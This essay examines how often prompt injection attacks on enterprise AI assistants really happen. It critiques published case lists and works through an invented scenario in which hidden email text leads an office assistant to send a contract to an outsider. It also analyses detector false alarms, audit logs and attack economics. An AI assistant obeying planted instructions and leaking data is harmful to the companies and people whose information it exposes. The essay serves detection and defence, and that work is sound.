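In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. They divide an attack into seven stages, from getting text into the model's context to achieving the attacker's goal, such as stealing data. In between, the attack may bypass the model's safeguards, search for useful information, persist into later conversations, receive new instructions from the attacker or spread to other systems.

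The researchers applied this scheme to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. They found that attacks had grown more elaborate, with none of the three cases from 2023 reaching four stages but 15 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 doing so. This is a useful description of what has become possible. (The paper gives three totals for cases with at least four stages: 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in a table. The 15 seems to cover only the latest period.)

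Brodt and colleagues' list of 36 cases is misleading as a record of attacks. They describe the cases as "prominent studies and real-world incidents" in the abstract but as "known incidents" in the section on them, and their table doesn't mark which are studies and which are incidents. Eight of the cases concern enterprise tools. These include EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and GeminiJack, and those three were researchers' demonstrations. Brodt and colleagues also write that attacks evolved into "campaigns", the word TechRadar used for ReLeak.

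In November 2024, a player in a public game persuaded an AI agent called Freysa to hand over $47,000 in cryptocurrency. Players paid to send the agent messages and tried to talk it into releasing the prize money. The case has been described as the first real-world financial loss, but it wasn't a theft, because the game's organisers had invited people to do this. It is still good evidence that a determined person can talk an agent out of its instructions.

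The list omits the Amazon Q wiper and the Nx attack, though both happened within its period. Anyone who reads the 36 cases as a history of attacks will therefore find many that researchers staged but not Nx, which a criminal carried out.

The number of cases grew from three in 2023 to 12 in 2024 and 21 after that, but this isn't evidence that crime increased. Brodt and colleagues chose prominent examples, and more researchers were looking for such flaws each year. Combining sources can also inflate the total. EchoLeak has a CVE record, is one of the 36 cases and is mentioned in Pustozerova and colleagues' paper, so anyone who added up the three sources without removing duplicates would count one demonstration as three incidents.

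The last column of this table gives each source's highest level of evidence that an enterprise assistant was manipulated. It excludes stolen tokens and attackers' own use of AI.

| Source | What it covers | Category for a misled assistant | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Intrusions it investigated in 2025 | None | 1, from its own authorised tests |
| Verizon | 22,000 confirmed breaches, using 2025 data | None among its main published findings | None in those findings |
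| IBM, 2025 edition | 600 organisations with a data breach | Prompt injection, for any AI application | 5 if the answers are accurate, but with no case to check |
| IBM, 2026 edition | 602 organisations with a data breach | Prompt injection, with an average cost | 5 on the same condition |
| OECD monitor | AI incidents and hazards | Security labels, which don't separate flaws from attacks | 1 for SearchLeak, despite its entry |
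| Lambros and Wilson | 6,639 labelled records, nearly all of software flaws | Prompt injection | 1, since a flaw record doesn't show an attack |
| Brodt and colleagues | 36 studies and incidents, 2023 to January 2026 | The whole list | 1 |

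## How an attack would be recognised

A survey or database can include an attack only if somebody recognised it. Attacks on an office assistant are hard to recognise because each step can look like ordinary work, and the records needed to tell the difference are in several systems. An invented incident at the furniture maker where the accounts clerk works illustrates the difficulties.

A thief has broken into the mailbox of a timber supplier. On 2 February the thief uses it to email a clerk at another company about a late delivery, and hides a paragraph of instructions in the email for any AI system that reads it. On 5 February the clerk asks the company's assistant, which can search the mailbox and send email, which deliveries are late. The assistant retrieves the supplier's email and follows the hidden instructions. It looks up the company's contract with a hotel chain and sends the prices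 and payment terms to an outside address. The clerk gets a correct answer about the deliveries. In September, somebody sends the hotel chain a fake invoice that matches the prices and payment terms in the contract.

| Stage | Trace that could exist | Who would hold it | Innocent event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The email and any filter's verdict on it | Customer | A newsletter with hidden formatting text |
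| Retrieval | A record that the assistant read the email | Customer | The assistant reads it because it is relevant |
| Model's response | The clerk's request, the retrieved text and the answer | Customer for the request and answer; perhaps only the vendor for the rest | A model makes an ordinary mistake |
| Tool use | The search and the "send" command, with the address | Customer or vendor, depending on the product | The clerk asks the assistant to send the contract to a lawyer |
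| Data leaving | The sent message, or a web request containing the data | Customer for email; vendor if the data leaves through its servers | Routine email to an outside adviser |
| Later misuse | The fake invoice | The hotel chain, then perhaps the police | The hotel chain leaks its own copy |

### What the records would contain

The email is the easiest trace to keep, but it is weak evidence of an attack. It came from a genuine supplier's account, so it would pass checks on the sender. Hidden text isn't unusual either, since marketing emails often hide the preview line that appears in an inbox.

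Copilot's audit log is a useful example of the retrieval records a customer can hold. According to Microsoft's documentation, each record identifies the user, the time and all the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed to answer the request. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction not to mention it as a source, but the log is supposed to include resources that the answer doesn't cite. If the log works as described, it would list the supplier's email.

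The log also records whether Microsoft detected a prompt injection in a resource. This would help less, because an email that got past the detector, as EchoLeak's did, would presumably be recorded the same way as a harmless one.

The audit log doesn't contain the text of the conversation. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft left it out for privacy and security. A guide for investigators that Microsoft published in June 2026 directs them to separate tools for the prompts and responses, according to TechInformed. Microsoft notes that investigators need the right permissions and policies in place to see the text. With the audit log alone, the furniture maker could establish that the assistant opened the supplier's email and the hotel contract while answering one question, but not what the clerk had asked.

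Even the full conversation may not include the attacker's text. In an example Microsoft (2026) gave in March, an analyst clicks a link to a genuine news article and asks an AI tool to summarise it. The attacker has added instructions to the end of the web address, after a # sign. Browsers don't send that part to the website, so the site's logs can't contain it, but the tool includes the whole address in the model's input. The only visible result is an unusually negative summary, which could also just be a poor one.

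The sent message would be good evidence if the company kept it. If the data had left in an image URL, as in EchoLeak, there would be no sent message, and the best record might be on the vendor's servers.

The fake invoice would probably be the first thing anyone noticed, but it would reveal very little about how the prices leaked. Both companies have copies of the contract, and their lawyers may too. The prices are the same whether an assistant, an employee or an intruder took them, so investigators would probably start with the hotel chain's own email accounts. The furniture maker could have planted a false contract with invented prices in the clerk's mailbox. If those prices turned up elsewhere, the company would know that the leak came from that mailbox, but not whether the assistant was responsible.

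### Why the access looks legitimate

The Drift thieves connected from addresses that Drift's own servers never used. But here the assistant opens the contract from the usual servers during working hours, and the clerk is allowed to read it. Microsoft (2025) writes that an attacker could cause "unintended actions using the user's credentials". Copilot's audit records also include the user's ID, so a careless investigator might well suspect the clerk.

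Looking for unusually heavy use wouldn't help either, because the thief needed only one question. Microsoft's guide treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as worth checking, although it warns that enthusiastic users, automated jobs and testing can all produce as many, according to TechInformed. Some agents let anyone use them without logging in, so investigators wouldn't even have a name to start from.

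The clerk asked about deliveries, but the assistant opened a hotel contract and emailed a stranger. To notice this unusual combination, somebody has to compare the request, the resources and the tool calls. In its announcement of the guide, Microsoft (2026) similarly recommends that investigators first establish who used the assistant and when, then what it accessed, and only then judge any alerts against that background.

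### Which traces would justify which level

Establishing a *delivered attempt* requires both the email with its hidden instructions and a record that the assistant read it. The email alone shows only that someone planted an instruction, and if nobody kept the email, the record can't show what it contained. Automatic flags also need checking. Microsoft's guide describes a positive result in Copilot's field for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) as a potential signal, and the same caution seems right for the injection field.

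For a *successful manipulation*, investigators would also need the clerk's request and an action that matches the hidden instructions but not the request. The outside address is the best evidence connecting the instructions to the action. If it appears in the hidden paragraph and the assistant then sent the contract there, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A strange answer after the assistant read a suspicious email is much weaker evidence, because models also make mistakes when there is no attack.

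Investigators could also give the assistant the same email again. If it followed the email's instructions, that would show the attack was possible. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence against an attack, because a model can respond differently to the same text and the vendor may have updated it since February.

To count as *confirmed harm*, the incident would also need evidence that the contract left the company, such as the mail server's record of the message. If the server had blocked the message, the attack would have been a successful manipulation without harm. The fake invoice could confirm that somebody stole the contract terms, but on its own it would not show how.

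The difference between the third and fourth levels can be very large. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analysed about 460,000 entries in a public contest whose data Microsoft released. Contestants wrote emails to make an email assistant send a particular message. The assistant retrieved 98% of the emails, but only 0.72% achieved the whole goal. Defences detected about half of the emails after retrieval, and another 47% got past them without causing the assistant to use a tool. Contestants could try repeatedly, so 0.72% isn't a success rate for criminals, but the results are a good reason not to count every email that reaches an assistant as a successful attack.

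Detecting an attack does not prove that it failed. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fifteen models on web pages with planted instructions, once as detectors and once while they carried out a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed the instructions, the same model flagged them as an attack in the detection test. An investigator who finds a flag should therefore still check what the assistant did next.

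### Ten attacks and ten thousand false alarms

So far the investigators have known which email to look at, but finding that email is harder. Suppose a large company receives 1,000,000 emails, 10 of which contain malicious instructions, and scans them with a detector that catches 99% of malicious emails and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

- Real attacks flagged: 99% of 10, or about 10.
- Harmless emails flagged: 1% of 999,990, or about 10,000.

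Only about one alert in 1,000 comes from a real attack. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person more than 20 working weeks, and that person would probably stop reading carefully before the end.

A higher catch rate would hardly help, since even a perfect one would catch only a tenth of an attack more. Reducing the share of harmless emails flagged from 1% to 0.01% would help a great deal, leaving about 100 false alarms and making one alert in 11 real. These figures assume 10 malicious emails. If the true number is lower, a smaller share of alerts would be real.

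Real detectors are often less accurate than the invented one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated fifteen detectors, partly on the results that tools return to an agent, such as database records and confirmations. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails, which would mean about 12,000 false alarms per million. It also flagged 30% of the harmless tool results in a simulated office and 67% in a simulated customer service department. Another, PIGuard, gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password change had worked.

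Catch rates also depended heavily on the test. With its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the detector PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a public test set that includes emails, but only 2% of those in the simulated office. Liu found 1,116 examples from BIPIA in PIGuard's training data. A company that chose PIGuard for its published score could therefore miss nearly every attack on its agent.

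The best detector for agents, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% and 100% of the attacks in the two simulations at the same false alarm rate. At its normal setting, it flagged none of the 339 harmless results from the simulated office, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of nearly 1%. It also flagged 1.1% of ordinary emails, web pages and software documentation. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged only 0.1% of that ordinary text, but caught just 10% of the BIPIA attacks when Liu allowed 1% false alarms. All the attacks came from public test sets, so Liu regards the catch rates as upper limits against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

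Using a much larger model as the detector doesn't eliminate false alarms. Among the leading models in *BrowseSafe++*, Opus 5.5 raised the fewest, but it still flagged 3.8% to 4.8% of harmless pages.

Attacks are hard to recognise mainly because ordinary office text is full of instructions. When Hashmi and colleagues examined harmless texts that their detector had wrongly flagged, the largest groups were technical instructions and discussions of security. Training on such examples can greatly reduce false alarms. One version of their detector flagged 65% of a set of harmless texts chosen because they contain suspicious words, and adding similar texts to its training data reduced this to 0.6%.

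### How combining signals helps

A company can reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when two things happen together, such as the detector flagging an email and the assistant then sending something to an address the user never mentioned. If the assistant does this after one harmless email in 1,000, and equally often whether or not the detector flagged the email, the 10,000 false alarms fall to about 10.

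In practice the two signals would be related. A genuine supplier who writes "please send the signed contract to our new office" could set off both, so there would be more than 10 false alarms. The alarm would also miss every attack that the assistant didn't act on, which is fine for stopping thefts but would make it a poor way to count attempts.

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) supports checking behaviour as well as text. Checking the model's response let through some legitimate retrieved material that the input filter had wrongly flagged, although the full set of defences still flagged 5.7% of all legitimate retrieved material.

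Hashmi and colleagues tested a more specific combination of signals, adding a check on whether the retrieved email called for an action the user hadn't requested. At a strict setting, this raised the detector's score on BIPIA from 0.18 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect and both missed attacks and false alarms lower the score. But the gain didn't carry over to a set of 1,272 attacks from the chip company NVIDIA, which covers many tools besides email. The share of those attacks it caught fell from 12% to 2%.

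The same researchers conclude that attacks become more predictable once the assistant has called a tool, but their results support this less strongly than it seems. They scored 0.94 on the same scale at predicting whether a tool call would go to the attacker's chosen address, but most of the calls apparently did, so guessing "yes" every time would also have scored well. On a measure that allows for this, they scored 0.63, where chance is 0.5. Checking the address is still a good idea, because software can compare it with the clerk's request without predicting anything.

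David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, which may mean logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. David C also suggests watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries. This should work best for a company's custom-built agent, because someone planning to attack a widely sold assistant could practise on their own account, where the victim would not see the failures.

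Microsoft's guide includes a search for two events within an hour of each other: an alert that a model's response contained credentials, and somebody listing the keys to the company's Azure AI service. Either could be innocent, but together they suggest that a thief is using what the model revealed. More generally, Australia's cyber security agency and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK tell organisations to establish "ongoing visibility" of their agents (ASD's ACSC, 2026).

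Google relies partly on fixed rules in Workspace, its office software. According to Gavish, these include asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up web addresses and restricting which tools an assistant can use one after another. A confirmation request would give the clerk a chance to notice the strange address. But if the clerk clicked "yes" without reading it, the theft would look authorised in the record, which could make the investigation harder. Google measures its defences by running simulated attacks with and without them. This is a sensible way to test a defence, but it doesn't show how many real attacks get through.

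### What an incident report should contain

Pustozerova and colleagues listed what investigators would need from an agent after an attack. Several of these items would settle specific questions about the furniture maker's incident.

| What the experts want recorded | What it would settle | What Microsoft lists for Copilot's audit log |
|---|---|---|
| All messages between user and agent | Whether the clerk asked for the contract | Message identifiers, without the text |
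| Data and memory that the agent read or changed, and where the data came from | Whether the supplier's email was in the model's input | Resources accessed, and whether Copilot read, created or modified them |
| Each tool call, with its exact values and result | Where the contract went | Names and versions of plugins |
| The chain of delegation, from the person or agent that started the task | Whether the clerk or another agent started it | The user and the agent |
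| Versions of tools and outside data | Whether a later test uses the same system | Versions of the agent, model and plugins |

The Copilot log covers much of this list. The biggest gap is in the tool calls, because a plugin's name doesn't show what the plugin sent or to whom. However, Microsoft's page describes only some of the common fields, and a company might find the missing details elsewhere, such as in its mail server's records.

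The experts also want the text of the model's reasoning, and a record of how much freedom the agent was designed to have and how much it used. If the furniture maker's assistant was supposed to ask before sending email, investigators would want to know whether it asked. When several agents work together, the report should include the messages between them, because the fault may lie in how they interact even if every component works as intended.

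Pustozerova and colleagues want the agent's context stored in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed, because a compromised agent might change its own logs. The concern is realistic, since one of the criminal tools that Proofpoint found produced calendar invitations with instructions for an assistant to delete the prompt afterwards. Their list is a preliminary proposal, and they leave open which items should be compulsory and how a company could store so much data efficiently.

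### Time limits, reporting duties and privacy

The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for six months, which may be too short, as Pustozerova and colleagues warned. The assistant sent the contract on 5 February, so a log kept for six months would be gone in early August, a month before the fake invoice. Microsoft's audit service keeps records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only if the customer has turned this on and pays for it. The Act also doesn't specify that the logs it requires must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation.

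The Act's duty to report serious incidents, in Article 73, has applied to providers of high-risk AI systems since 2 August 2026. It would therefore fall on the assistant's vendor rather than the furniture maker, and an assistant that summarises email probably isn't high-risk. A résumé screener probably is, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even for a high-risk system, the theft of a commercial contract might not be one of the harms that trigger the duty.

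If the email had included personal data, the furniture maker might have had to report a breach under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Officials would then have learned of the leak, but not of the assistant's role in it unless the company had discovered that role.

The newest American guide is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence and notifying the government. It covers "uninstructed" actions by highly capable agents, and its definition excludes anything an adversary directed an agent to do, so it would not apply to the furniture maker's incident. A company might not know this at first, because until it finds the hidden paragraph, an assistant that emails a contract to a stranger looks like one that has gone wrong by itself.

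Keeping better records can reduce privacy. A complete log of the clerk's assistant would contain much of the clerk's mailbox, perhaps including colleagues' salaries or medical notes, and an attacker could steal the log itself. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with saving everything in case of an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues consider an attacker who targets a company because it will have to file a report, hoping that the report will disclose the company's secrets.

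They therefore distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose, and suggest that published reports use broad categories instead of descriptions. The categories need to be broad enough that readers can't work out which company a report is about, but narrow enough to tell one kind of attack from another. Their most encouraging precedent is European aviation, where pilots and others must report certain safety events, the authorities remove identifying details, and the rules protect the people who file reports from punishment.

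## What the shortage of confirmed cases implies

Nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which an outsider hid instructions in an email or document and got a company's office AI assistant to hand over data. Some companies in IBM's survey may have suffered such a theft, but IBM published no checkable details. Either these thefts are rare or they seldom come to light. A short calculation shows how far the public record can settle the question, but the result depends mostly on a number nobody knows.

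### What zero cases can rule out

Suppose outsiders carry out an average of A successful attacks of this kind a year, and each has probability q of being publicly confirmed, which requires somebody to detect the theft, trace it to the assistant and disclose it. There will then be Aq confirmed cases a year on average. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a year with no confirmed case is e^(−Aq).

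If A attacks occur in a year and each has probability q of becoming a confirmed case, the chance of seeing no confirmed cases falls to 5% when Aq reaches about 3. A year without a confirmed case therefore rules out more than about 3/q attacks at 95% confidence.

| Chance that an attack becomes public (q) | Upper limit on attacks a year (3/q) | Chance of no cases with 5 attacks a year | Chance of no cases with 100 attacks a year | How strongly no cases favours 5 over 100 |
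|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | 8% | Practically nil | Over a billion to 1 |
| 20% | 15 | 37% | 2 in a billion | About 180 million to 1 |
| 5% | 60 | 78% | 0.7% | About 116 to 1 |
| 1% | 300 | 95% | 37% | 2.6 to 1 |

If one attack in five became public, a year without public cases would almost rule out a rate of 100 attacks a year. If only one in a hundred did, such a year would be weak evidence against that rate. In that case, someone who initially thought 5 and 100 attacks a year were equally likely would now give 5 a 72% chance.

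These numbers are illustrative, because q is unknown. The Drift thefts give a rough idea of one part of it, the chance that a victim goes public. Of the 700 or so possible victims, 22 (about 3%) had confirmed within a few weeks that they were affected. Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and others may have spoken up later. If 3% of victims disclosed a theft through an assistant, and companies detected and traced 30% of such thefts, which seems generous, q would be about 1%.

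The formula applies only to a kind of attack with no confirmed case. It can't be used for attacks on business agents in general, because an outsider very probably manipulated Cline's agent. It also can't be used for attacks that use stolen tokens, because the Drift case is beyond doubt.

It also assumes that attacks are independent, which wouldn't be true of a mass campaign. Suppose attackers used one poisoned email to steal from 700 companies, and each company had only a 1% chance of publicly confirming it. There would be a 99.9% chance that at least one confirmed it, and the others would then know what to look for. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore good evidence against a mass campaign, but poor evidence against a few dozen careful thefts.

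### Why thieves might prefer other methods

Attacks on assistants may be rare because they are unprofitable, even if they work in demonstrations. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who prey on internet users have limited gains and real costs, so they need either methods that work cheaply on many people or a cheap way to find the few worthwhile victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of using a dog's name to get into its owner's bank account. This may occasionally work, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

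*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about AI. Computing gradients is a mathematical method for finding small changes to an input that will fool a model. Academics had published many such attacks, but the paper found no evidence of criminals using them in the industry cases it examined. Phishing pages could get past a commercial AI detector with simple, decades-old tricks. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey of people who work with machine learning, found that some attacks on these systems did happen but were less common than ordinary security incidents.

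This evidence is weaker for prompt injection than it looks. Hiding a paragraph in an email requires no mathematics, so if criminals prefer simple tactics, they might well use this one. Searching for flaws can also be cheap. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists a report by the independent researcher Johann Rehberger, who spent $500 testing the coding agent Devin and found that it had no protection against injected commands.

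In an attack on an office assistant, getting the data out probably takes the most work. Aim's researchers needed about three months to understand Copilot, and then had to find an opening in Microsoft's list of trusted domains. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a simple model by Carlini and colleagues that applies here. In this model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the attack.

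If a thief spent $20,000 finding a way to get data out of a particular assistant, and each stolen mailbox earned $200, the thief would need 100 victims to break even. If the vendor noticed after 30 and closed the route for every customer at once, the thief would lose $14,000. A thief who uses stolen passwords has no such development cost and doesn't depend on a single flaw staying unfixed.

That economic argument applies to people who want money from many victims. It offers little reassurance about a competitor who wants the furniture maker's prices or a government that wants one ministry's email, because neither needs the attack to scale and either may be willing to spend $20,000 on a single mailbox.

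*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises a related doubt about motive. Many of the supposedly real-world attacks it reviewed came from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. Academics had carried out some of them without malice, even against systems in real use, and it was unclear who else would want to. Attackers have a much clearer motive to target an assistant that can read contracts and payroll files.

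### Unreliable attacks and central fixes

An attack that works in a paper may also fail against a private system. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* tested attacks on commercial image recognition services. Earlier studies reported success rates of over 95%, but the attacks worked less well on live services, partly because of common mistakes in the research. The email contest that Hashmi and colleagues analysed is closer to an attack on an office assistant, and less than 1% of its entries achieved their whole goal.

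Apruzzese and colleagues add that attackers may get no useful feedback from a closed system. If an email like EchoLeak's had failed, the sender would have received nothing, and could not have known whether the filter had blocked it, the model had ignored it, or the employee was away.

But anyone can buy Copilot and practise on it, and the Cato and Varonis attacks worked on the actual product. A low success rate also matters little when an attacker can send another thousand emails for almost nothing. It would matter more to a thief with one target, who can't send the same person many suspicious messages without risking discovery.

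Central fixes are a better explanation for the lack of copycats, since Microsoft closed EchoLeak and ReLeak before the researchers explained them.

Other vendors were slower. In August 2025 Rehberger published a report a day on flaws in AI tools, including ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. According to Willison, vendors had fixed some of the flaws, but in an "alarming number of cases" they had missed Rehberger's deadline of 90 or 120 days. Willison thought that for most of the unfixed flaws, a fix would have made the tool much less useful. He had suggested in 2022 that some systems perhaps shouldn't be built until somebody found a robust solution, and he now wrote that they seemed to have been built anyway.

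Criminals therefore had published methods for products that people were still using, but no confirmed wave of thefts followed. Google likewise found little use of published methods on the open web. So quick fixes can't be the whole explanation. Either few criminals were interested, or some used the methods without anyone finding out.

### Why attacks might stay hidden

The second possibility is realistic, since the furniture maker might never have connected a fake invoice with its assistant. Public records of attacks on ordinary software can also have large gaps. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which software flaws attackers use, set up decoy copies of the medical records system OpenEMR in November 2026. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that the first attacks arrived within a day. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks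 using eight different flaws, none of which was on CISA's list of exploited flaws.

The idea that attacks are happening but staying hidden fits any record, even an empty one, so it is more useful to consider which attacks could stay hidden. Extortionists have to tell their victims about a theft, and members of a Telegram channel boasted about the Drift thefts whether or not they had committed them. If extortion groups had been stealing email through Copilot, somebody would probably have said so by now. Espionage and invoice fraud could more easily stay hidden, because the attackers don't announce what they have done.

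Victims have their own reasons for not reporting attacks. A company that admits an outsider tricked its assistant may face angry customers and lawsuits, and has to explain which confidential files the assistant could open. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that fear of exposing trade secrets can lead to under-reporting, and compare this with the difficulty of verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

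The incident accounts that companies publish may leave out the most useful details. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*When Your AI Becomes a Target*, 2024) could assemble only 32 AI security incidents from earlier reports and new ones they collected. The published accounts often lacked crucial information about the company and its AI application, so the team couldn't properly investigate the attackers' motives.

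Vendors also have a reason to keep attacks quiet. A vendor that discovers a single theft can tell the affected customer privately and fix the flaw without announcing that attackers had used it. There is no evidence that Microsoft did this with Copilot. But AWS's first notice about Amazon Q understated what had happened, so vendors' early statements can be too favourable to themselves.

However, many people would gain from making a real case public. Security companies already get headlines from demonstrations, and the first to document an actual theft through Copilot would get many more. Outsiders exposed the attempt on Cline's agent, although they had GitHub's public records to work from.

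Incident responders such as Mandiant see inside companies and publish what they learn. Mandiant's review of 2025 contains no real case of a misled assistant, which is at least modest evidence that such cases are rare. On balance, cost seems the best explanation for the absence of mass thefts, but a small number of targeted thefts could easily have been kept secret.

### How often attackers exploit ordinary flaws

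Experience with ordinary software suggests that a dozen flaws can be found in AI assistants without any of them having led to a crime.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 software flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. That equals 1.4% of the flaws published in those six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The two counts don't cover the same flaws, because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication. VulnCheck (2026) followed a single year's flaws and found a similar rate. Attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws numbered in 2025 by the end of that year, although people had written more than 14,000 exploits for them. Much of the newer exploit code came from AI and didn't work.

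If researchers have found 40 flaws in enterprise assistants and attackers exploit them at the ordinary rate of 1.4%, the expected number of exploited flaws is 40 × 0.014, or 0.56, and there is a 57% chance that none has been exploited. Finding none exploited would be surprising only if there were more than 200 flaws. The absence of known exploitation among the Copilot flaws is therefore roughly what one would expect, even if assistants are not unusually hard to attack.

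Timing makes zero confirmed cases even less surprising. Only 23% of the exploited flaws in Garrity's count showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication. The other 77%, where evidence appeared only later, can't happen when a vendor fixes the flaw centrally before publishing it. Excluding them lowers the expected number of exploited flaws among 40 to about 0.13.

The comparison is imperfect, though, and some of the differences point the other way:

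- Many of the recorded flaws are in obscure software that hardly anyone would attack. Copilot has millions of users and can read their email, so a flaw in it should be more attractive than the average one.
- Attackers leave clearer traces in ordinary software. VulnCheck's decoys caught attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, of which only 12 were on CISA's list. If Copilot flaws are harder to watch, the same amount of crime would produce fewer known cases.
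- Prompt injection often needs no catalogued flaw, so counting flaws misses some of the ways in.
- The rate counts flaws, not victims. A single exploited flaw could affect thousands of companies.

The VulnCheck data also contains direct evidence that outsiders attack AI products. Garrity found 28 exploited flaws in systems for building models, running agents and automating work with AI. Attackers broke into servers running one of these systems, Langflow, to steal credentials and install software to mine cryptocurrency. They seem to have treated the AI systems much like any other poorly protected server, which fits Apruzzese and colleagues' view of criminals.

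### The argument over false confidence

Few people seem to claim that criminals are already using AI assistants to steal companies' email on a large scale. People disagree about how the lack of confirmed cases should affect a company's decision about how much to protect.

Apruzzese and colleagues think defenders should count costs as attackers do. Real attackers don't launch attacks that are too expensive, and real developers won't build defences against attacks that are unlikely to happen. When other researchers asked practitioners whether they secured their machine learning systems, the answer was "Why do so?" That answer isn't necessarily complacent, since defending against an attack nobody carries out takes time away from dealing with stolen passwords. Apruzzese and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of their evidence, writing that real attackers may use the mathematical methods,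 "but we cannot prove it (yet)!"

Rehberger writes that "organizations confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rehberger borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation ignores a safety rule, nothing bad happens, and ignoring it becomes normal. Some people blame this kind of failure for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

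A company whose assistant has never been attacked has learned nothing about how well the assistant would withstand an attack. If there are no headline-grabbing examples of economic harm, Willison wonders, "is anyone going to care?"

Neither of them says that attacks are frequent. In August 2026 an interviewer asked Rehberger how likely an ordinary user was to encounter one. According to *How prompt injection attacks work* (1P_nick, 2026), published by the password company 1Password, Rehberger called it a good question and gave no number. Rehberger said that an agent can take a harmful action because of an attacker or because the model made a mistake, and that limiting its access protects against both. This is a good argument for precautions because it doesn't depend on how many attackers there are.

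In January 2026, Willison forecast a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, 2026). The worst version would be a worm, a self-spreading program that uses prompt injection to infect developers' computers and then adds itself to the packages they publish. Willison admitted that he had made a similar prediction every six months and that none had come true.

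With about a month left in Willison's forecast period, the closest known case so far is the Cline incident, which happened only six weeks after he made the forecast. It was the kind of attack he predicted, involving a coding agent, a probable prompt injection and a poisoned npm package. But the package didn't spread by itself and the damage was small, so it was not the disaster he predicted.

The failed predictions of a headline-grabbing disaster are more informative than the lack of known thefts, because such a disaster is public by definition, so q is close to 1. Willison first warned about building these systems in September 2022. If disasters had happened at an average rate of one a year since then, there would have been only about a 4% chance of reaching January 2026 without one, so the average rate was probably lower. But agents had much less access in 2022 than they have now, so the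 average over those years may be a poor guide to the next year.

### Possible damage and future frequency

Even if attacks are rare today, the possible loss can be large. A company that suffers a $10,000 phishing loss ten times a year loses $100,000 a year. If it also has a one in fifty chance each year of a $5 million theft through its assistant, that risk costs it another $100,000 a year on average, although it will probably go decades without such a theft. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that sophisticated attacks on AI models are currently uncommon, but recommend preparing for them because the impact could be high and an agent's autonomy could make it worse.

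Many organizations could also suffer losses at the same time. All Copilot customers depend on the same service, so Microsoft can fix a flaw for all of them at once, but a criminal who found the flaw first could use it against any of them. The Drift thefts spread from one supplier to many customers in much the same way.

How often these attacks happen in future depends on how the attacker's costs and rewards change. In the earlier example, the thief needed 100 victims to recover the $20,000 cost of finding the flaw. If an AI model could find the same flaw for $2,000, ten victims would be enough, and the attack would still be profitable if the vendor stopped it after 30. AI is already helping to find ordinary security flaws. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice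 the total for 2025, and VulnCheck credits AI with helping to find most of them.

It is less clear that making flaws easier to find has led to more attacks. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports a study by Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, which found that published flaws had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%. In October Microsoft published 1,415 advisories, and attackers had exploited only one of the flaws they covered. Garrity found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had hardly changed since 2024, at around 200 in each half-year. But *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a Google finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. These figures probably measure different things,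 and all of them may be too early, since evidence of exploitation often appears months later.

SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google also made a forecast about prompt injection itself. In April 2026, it expected attacks on the web to "soon grow in both scale and complexity". Criminals were selling tools for writing injections by July, which fits the forecast, but Proofpoint had still not seen regular or large-scale use in email. The forecast is hard to score because it has no number or date.

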